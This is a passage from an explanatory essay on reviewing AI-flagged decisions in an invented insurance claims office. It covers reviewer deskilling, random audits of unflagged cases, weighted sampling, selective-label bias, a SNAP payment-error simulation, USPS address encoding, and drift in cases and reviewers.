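Reviewers should keep some responsibility, since De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite research in which holding people accountable reduced automation bias. But it would be fairer to hold a reviewer responsible only for what she could have done. To make that possible, the office should record her decision, what the case file displayed, how long the queue was and which actions she could take. If the deciding fact was missing from the file, whoever designed the file is responsible.

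### Losing skill without ordinary cases

Even a reviewer with enough time, information and authority may lose the ability to decide a case herself. Bainbridge predicted this for plant operators in 1983, and some evidence from medicine now supports the prediction.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres began using software that points out possible growths. They included only colonoscopies done without the software. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

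The doctors were experienced, which makes the result more worrying, but the study was observational, so something else that changed between the two periods may explain it. Critics pointed out that the centres did many more colonoscopies in the second period, and that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built over years. The doctors may instead have become used to waiting for the software's marks and searched less actively without them. That habit might be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but detection would still be lower until then.

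The claims office faces a slower version of the problem because new staff may never learn the skill. Fern Halper, an industry analyst, told TechTarget that junior staff whose ordinary work has gone to AI agents are not learning the processes they need for complex exceptions. She offers no measurements, but the Allegheny result somewhat supports her argument. Those screeners had all learned to decide without a score, and offices that automate their ordinary cases will eventually run out of people who learned that way.

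The most direct remedy is for reviewers to decide ordinary claims regularly, which need not take much time. If each of the office's twelve reviewers decided ten a day without seeing the software's answer, this would take eight hours in total, about half the time they now spend waiting for flagged claims. New staff could do more before they handle exceptions. Everyone should see the right answer after each claim.

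## Checking unflagged cases and learning from flagged ones

The invented claims office can also use the ordinary claims that reviewers decide for practice to estimate how many errors its software misses, if it draws them at random from the 8,800 claims a day that the software did not flag. It can't estimate this from the 1,200 flagged claims alone. If those contain 160 errors, the software is catching 80% of all errors if the unflagged claims contain 40, but only 29% if they contain 400.

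### How much a clean audit proves

In a random audit, someone checks cases drawn by chance from those that nobody flagged. Suppose the office checks 300 unflagged claims in a day. With 40 errors among 8,800 claims, the chance of finding none is about

$$\left(1-\frac{40}{8800}\right)^{300} \approx 0.25$$

The audit finds no errors about one day in four. If 1% of the unflagged claims were wrong, a sample of 300 would still contain no errors about 5% of the time. After a clean audit, the office can therefore be 95% confident only that the error rate is below 1%. A rate of 1% would mean 88 errors a day, more than twice the true number.

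If the office pooled its results over 20 days, it would have checked 6,000 claims and found about 27 errors, and it could estimate the daily number of errors to within about 15. But 300 checks at four minutes each take 20 hours a day, and the twelve reviewers have only 16 hours to spare between them. Checking only the 120 practice claims each day would fit in that time, though after 20 days the estimate could still be off by about 24 errors a day.

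The auditor also has to be better than an ordinary reviewer. The 300 claims contain one or two wrong decisions on average. Someone who catches 75% of wrong decisions and objects to 2% of right ones would report about one real error and six false alarms. The office would conclude that 2.3% of its unflagged claims were wrong, five times the true rate. A second person should therefore settle every disagreement and have enough time to phone the pharmacy or the fire service.

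### Sampling where the losses are

Suppose 8,400 typical claims and 400 unusual ones go unflagged each day, with 20 errors in each group. If an error costs $200 on a typical claim and $2,000 on an unusual one, the daily totals are $4,000 and $40,000. A simple random sample of 300 unflagged claims would include only about 14 unusual ones, and about half the time it would contain none of the expensive errors. *ProxyGuard* (2026), a paper on auditing released data, warns that a random audit can be uninformative about a rare group even when the total sample looks large.

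The office could instead check 100 typical claims and 200 unusual ones, and would then find about ten of the expensive errors. To correct for the uneven sampling, it divides the loss from each error it finds by π, the chance that the claim had of being in the sample:

$$\text{estimated loss} = \sum_i \frac{\text{loss}_i}{\pi_i}$$

An error on a typical claim counts 84 times, and one on an unusual claim counts twice. The standard error of the estimated loss, a measure of how far the estimate typically falls from the truth, drops from about $48,000 to $12,000. A simple random sample would need about 3,200 claims to do as well. But the estimated number of errors becomes somewhat less certain because it now depends heavily on only 100 typical claims.

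An office may also be wrong about where its losses are. The sampling method in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) allows for this by drawing some cases purely at random and the rest from groups where errors vary most in their effects.

Checking every flagged case would still leave most of the uncertainty about the overall error rate. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) reports a human audit of 508 test questions for AI systems that write database queries. The auditors checked all 73 questions whose reference answers looked suspect, 40 of the 130 in which an earlier check had found no defect, and 40 of the 305 that had never been examined. They estimated that 17.5% of the reference answers were defective (range 12.2% to 22.8%). Three quarters of the variance in that estimate came from the 305 questions that had never been examined.

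Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, use random checks to adjust the flags automatically. A person checks every case whose confidence is below a cut-off, and each remaining case with a small "spot-check" probability γ. The goal is that no more than a share α of all errors escapes checking. Each time a check finds an error, the cut-off moves by a fixed step size multiplied by

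$$\frac{1-\pi-\alpha}{\pi}$$

where π is the chance that this case had of being checked. Take an α of 20%, the share of errors the claims office now fails to flag, and a γ of 3%. An error in a flagged claim lowers the cut-off by 0.2 steps, so the software flags slightly fewer claims. An error found by a spot check raises it by about 26 steps, because that error stands for some 33 like it, most of which nobody saw.

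Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share of unchecked errors approaches the target as errors accumulate, even if the confidence scores are poor, though people then have to check more cases. In tests on existing labelled data, results were mostly close to the target, but two of the method's three versions slightly exceeded it on replies to prompts designed to defeat safety filters. The method assumes that the auditor is always right, and its target treats all errors as equally serious.

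### What software learns from reviewed cases alone

If the office retrains its software on claims with a known right answer, most of them will be claims that somebody chose to review, and these differ from the rest. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, child welfare, credit, financial auditing and content moderation.

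The bias can reverse what the software learns. Suppose that 1% of claims with neat paperwork have a fault that the form can't show. Clerks who answer the phone notice something odd about half of these and send them for review, along with 2% of the other neat claims. Then 20% of the neat claims that reach a reviewer are faulty. If only 10% of the messy claims that reviewers see are faulty, the software learns to treat neat paperwork as a warning sign, even though only 0.5% of the neat claims that nobody reviewed are faulty.

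Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found a similar reversal in heart medicine. They trained three models on electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from patients whose doctors had ordered an invasive test of the heart's arteries. The models predicted which of these patients would get a stent or bypass within ten days, and scored 0.740–0.770, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The researchers also compared the models' predictions for patients whose doctors had not ordered the test with serious heart events in the next 30 days. Here the models scored 0.381–0.478, so they tended to rank patients who later had such events as safer than patients who did not.

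A doctor who orders the test despite a normal ECG usually has another reason, such as worrying symptoms or a blood result. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore appear to predict disease. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups had different outcome measures, but a poorly matched outcome would normally move scores towards 0.5, not below it. In a second experiment, models trained on forms of heart disease that show clearly on an ECG scored 0.680–0.709 among untested patients. A model trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, scored 0.310.

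Reweighting the reviewed cases to resemble the full population may not fix this. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections of this kind often fail, even when the records contain everything that influenced the decision to review. Random audits can supply outcomes for kinds of claims that nobody would otherwise review, which no weighting can do. The office should therefore add audited claims to its training data and set some aside to test each new version of the model.

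### Flags plus ordinary review in a food-assistance simulation

A simulation of the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income American households buy food, shows what people can add by searching cases that AI has not flagged. States already draw a large random sample of SNAP households every month, and auditors re-interview them and work out what they should have received. From October 2027, a 2025 law will require states whose payment errors reach 6% of benefits to pay at least 5% of benefit costs.

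*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) uses the audit records to compare three ways of checking cases before payment. In the first, reviewers check only the specific discrepancies that an AI system has flagged. In the second, ordinary review, they search chosen parts of the file, such as earned income, in the cases that a statistical model rates as riskiest. In the third, they check the flags first and then apply ordinary review to cases without any.

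Chohlas-Wood assumed that AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in a case file and that 80% of flags would be real; no AI system read any files. Checking a flag takes five minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time, so flags alone can correct at most 64% of the visible errors. An ordinary check of one part of a file takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time. AI can't detect income that the applicant never reported, because the file contains no trace of it, but an ordinary check may.

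The table shows how many of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6% could get below it.

| Assumption | AI flags alone | Ordinary review alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main assumptions | 19 | 25 | 26 |
| AI can detect fewer kinds of error | 14 | 25 | 25 |
| AI can also detect unreported information | 27 | 25 | 27 |
| AI flags 60% of visible errors | 17 | 25 | 25 |
| AI flags all visible errors | 21 | 25 | 27 |
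| Reviewers correct 60% of real flagged errors | 17 | 25 | 24 |
| Ordinary checks succeed 80% of the time | 19 | 27 | 27 |

Flags alone quickly brought California's error rate below 6%, but not Massachusetts's, because AI could not detect enough of the errors there. Ordinary review alone reached that target in both states but took much more time. Across the 25 jurisdictions where both ordinary and combined review reached the target, ordinary review typically took about seven times as much time. That ratio fell to 2.8 when ordinary checks succeeded 80% of the time.

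Under the combined method, reviewers check only the flag in a flagged case, so they can miss anything else in it. When Chohlas-Wood let them search other parts of flagged cases too, all 27 jurisdictions reached the target, usually at a higher cost. A claims reviewer who sees only the question in the case file could also miss a second error.

The results are optimistic in some respects. The starting error rates were generally a few points below the official ones, the simulation chose the best set of checks with hindsight, and the costs exclude building the AI system. The simulation also did not measure delays or wrongful refusals. The seven-to-one ratio depends on untested assumptions. The case for searching some unflagged files is stronger, because flags alone were not enough in some jurisdictions under every assumption except that AI could detect unreported information.

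### The whole chain in the claims office

The claims office can now work out its final results. Its software never flags 40 of its 200 daily errors. Reviewers pass another 40 and spoil about 21 right decisions, so 101 errors remain. If *r* is the recall of the flags, and *d* and *f* are again the rates at which reviewers correct wrong decisions and spoil right ones, then

$$\text{errors left} = 200(1-rd) + f(1200-200r)$$

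The table compares some possible improvements. The losses are based on the earlier split between typical and unusual claims and on the assumption that a spoiled decision is as bad as any other error.

| Invented office, one day | Never flagged | Seen but passed | Spoiled | Errors left | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 40 | 40 | 21 | 101 | $134,000 |
| Software flags 90% of errors instead of 80% | 20 | 45 | 20 | 85 | $117,000 |
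| Reviewers correct 85% instead of 75% | 40 | 24 | 21 | 85 | $106,000 |
| Reviewers spoil 1% instead of 2% | 40 | 40 | 10 | 90 | $123,000 |
| All three | 20 | 27 | 10 | 57 | $77,000 |

Better flags and better correction remove about the same number of errors, but better correction saves $28,000 a day and better flags save $17,000, because most flagged errors are on unusual claims, where each error costs more. Better flags also help less than expected because reviewers let through a quarter of the newly flagged errors. Perfect flags would still leave about 70 errors, compared with 61 for perfect correction.

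The second row assumes that the software picks its 1,200 claims more accurately. If it reached 90% by flagging 600 more claims instead, reviewers would correct 15 more errors but turn about 12 more correct decisions into wrong ones, and the extra reviews would cost $12,000. This office would probably benefit most from investing in a better case file or more time per claim. An office with weak flags and excellent reviewers would probably benefit more from improving its flags, so each office has to measure each stage.

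### Turning a recurring exception into a rule

The office can prevent some errors and reviews by finding patterns in its exceptions. If 60 flags a day come from power cuts ordered by the fire service, a rule for those claims would save four hours of review a day. The case file already has a place for reviewers to note the deciding fact, and these notes make such patterns easier to find.

The reviewers' decisions are a good starting point for the rule, but they don't prove that it is right. If every reviewer has overlooked the same exclusion in the policy, the rule will repeat the mistake. The office should first have someone check the decisions against the policy wording. It should then test the rule on old claims, including ones that resemble the flagged claims but should be decided differently. For example, a rule that pays "whenever an authority cuts off the power" might work on every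 flagged claim and still pay customers whose supplier disconnected them for unpaid bills. The office should also run the rule for a few weeks without letting it settle any claims.

The person responsible for the policy should approve the rule, because the rule determines what customers get. Developers can confirm that it works as written, and reviewers can point out cases it would get wrong. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proposes a similar division for fraud checks. The people who own the risk set the acceptable error rates in advance, the software may approve or block payments only where random audits support it, and analysts handle everything else.

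A sound rule can fail when something around it changes. The US Postal Service (USPS) uses software to compare packages' scanned measurements with the postage paid. The software accepts scans only from machines on a trusted list, and USPS did not add one machine type's new name to that list. *Technical Errors Caused Revenue Loss* (2026), an alert from the USPS inspector general, disclosed the problem in July. Morton reports in *USPS Coding Error Missed $22.6 Million In Postage* that the software ignored 30–50 million scans a week starting in March. By the end of May, it had missed an estimated $22.6 million in underpaid postage and $6.1 million in overpayments.

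An ignored scan raises no flag, so reviewing flagged packages would not have exposed this. A daily count of accepted scans for each type of machine probably would have. The claims office needs similar counts for its rules, and its random audits should include claims that a new rule has settled. Each rule should also have an owner who must review it by a set date.

### The addresses that machines could not read

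USPS also has one of the longest records of exceptions becoming routine. When its machines can't read an address, they send an image to a remote encoding centre, where an operator types in the missing information. The centre sends the result back to the sorting plant, which prints a barcode on the letter so that machines can handle it from then on. According to the 2002 edition of USPS's *Postal Operations*, operators often see the machine's partial results, which saves keystrokes.

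USPS planned from the start to shrink this operation as the machines improved. It had 55 centres in 1998 and 20 in 2002. The 2006 edition of *Postal Operations* lists 12, and USPS's *Network Optimization* lists three in 2009. Only the Salt Lake City centre has remained since 2014. Srihari and Setlur report in *Pattern Recognition at the US Postal Service* that the machines' success rate rose from 35% in 1996 to 90% in 2004, while manual keying fell from 24 billion pieces a year to 6 billion. Srihari's group had worked on the recognition software. By 2015 the Salt Lake City centre was processing 2 billion images a year, according to The Salt Lake Tribune.

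In 2024 it still received about 2.3 million images a day and employed more than 730 people, though machines could read about 99% of addresses, according to USPS's *The Postal Service’s digital detectives are marking a milestone*. Better software caused part of the decline, but people also sent far fewer handwritten letters.

The remaining work became harder and more varied. USPS moved large envelopes, parcels and forwarded mail to the centres, and later added customs declarations. The Postal Record (2022), the letter carriers' magazine, quotes the centre's manager as saying that the machines took the easier mail and left images that take longer to decipher. Operators still had to finish an image every 4.1 seconds, and the centre tested their speed and accuracy twice a week. They also labelled images to train AI.

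Some exceptions call for more information or clearer input rather than better reading software. If an envelope says only "123 Main St" and the town has both a north and a south Main Street, even perfect character recognition can't show which one is meant. Srihari and Setlur describe a plan to consult a commercial database that shows which house the named person lives in. Canada Post considered copying the encoding centres but decided to require printed addresses instead, according to The Postal Record. Similarly, the claims office might avoid more reviews by asking customers to say who cut off the power than by improving the software that interprets their notes.

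The 99% figure measures how many addresses machines can read, not how many they read correctly. If a machine confidently misreads a 1 as a 7, the letter goes to the wrong house and no operator sees the image. USPS tracked such errors. Route Fifty's *Postal Service's upgrades of electronic mail readers exceed target goals* (1999) describes a contract that rewarded the supplier both for reading more handwritten mail and for making fewer mistakes. Without the second incentive, a supplier could earn more by having the machines guess.

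### Drift in cases and in reviewers

Every estimate in the chain becomes less reliable with age. Drift in cases means that the claims or the right answers change, perhaps because the insurer rewrites its policy or fraudsters find a new method. Deng proves that past audits alone can't establish today's error rate, because the same old records are compatible with very different errors today. The office has to assume a limit on how fast the rate can rise. In Deng's method, automation may continue only if

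$$U + L \times \text{age} \le \text{limit}$$

where *U* is a cautious estimate from the audits, *L* the assumed maximum rise per day and *age* the average age of the evidence. Suppose the claims office has a limit of 1%, a cautious estimate of 0.6% and evidence that is 30 days old on average. If it allows for a rise of 0.01 percentage points a day, the total is 0.9% and automation continues. If it allows for 0.02 points, the total is 1.2% and people take over.

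Deng tested the method on three sets of financial records with simulated audits. When it assumed no drift, the method automated 84%, 67% and 81% of events, and people still had to review 24%, 46% and 43%. These shares overlap because people also audit some automated events. It took longer to gather enough evidence to justify automation when there were too few audits, while too many audits used up the time that automation was supposed to save.

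Reviewers' accuracy also changes over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 82.7% of normal mammograms in the early morning but only 71.7% in the late morning. If the claims reviewers' accuracy fell by as much for a whole day, they would turn about 115 more correct decisions into wrong ones. Mou and colleagues built a routing system that tracks each expert's recent record and sends fewer cases to one who is getting worse. It did better than systems that assume constant skill, but the experts were simulated. In a real office, the system often couldn't react the same day because it takes longer to find out whether a reviewer was right.

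Planted test claims of constant difficulty can help distinguish the two kinds of drift, which the override rate can't do. If reviewers catch fewer of the planted errors, the reviewers or their working conditions have probably changed. If they catch as many as before but random audits find more errors, the likelier cause is a change in the software or the claims.

### What to report

A manager needs only a few regular figures to follow all this, each with its margin of error and the dates it covers:

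- errors left per 10,000 claims after review, and what they cost the office and its customers
- the error rate among unflagged claims, from random audits
- the share of wrong decisions that reviewers correct and the share of right ones they spoil
- the longest waits for urgent and for other claims

Coverage and the number of flags are useful for planning staffing, but they are poor measures of success. Chatrath and colleagues point out that the share of cases a system defers doesn't measure what happens to those cases afterwards. The number of completed reviews has the same weakness, because under Robodebt a review could count as completed even if it produced a false debt.
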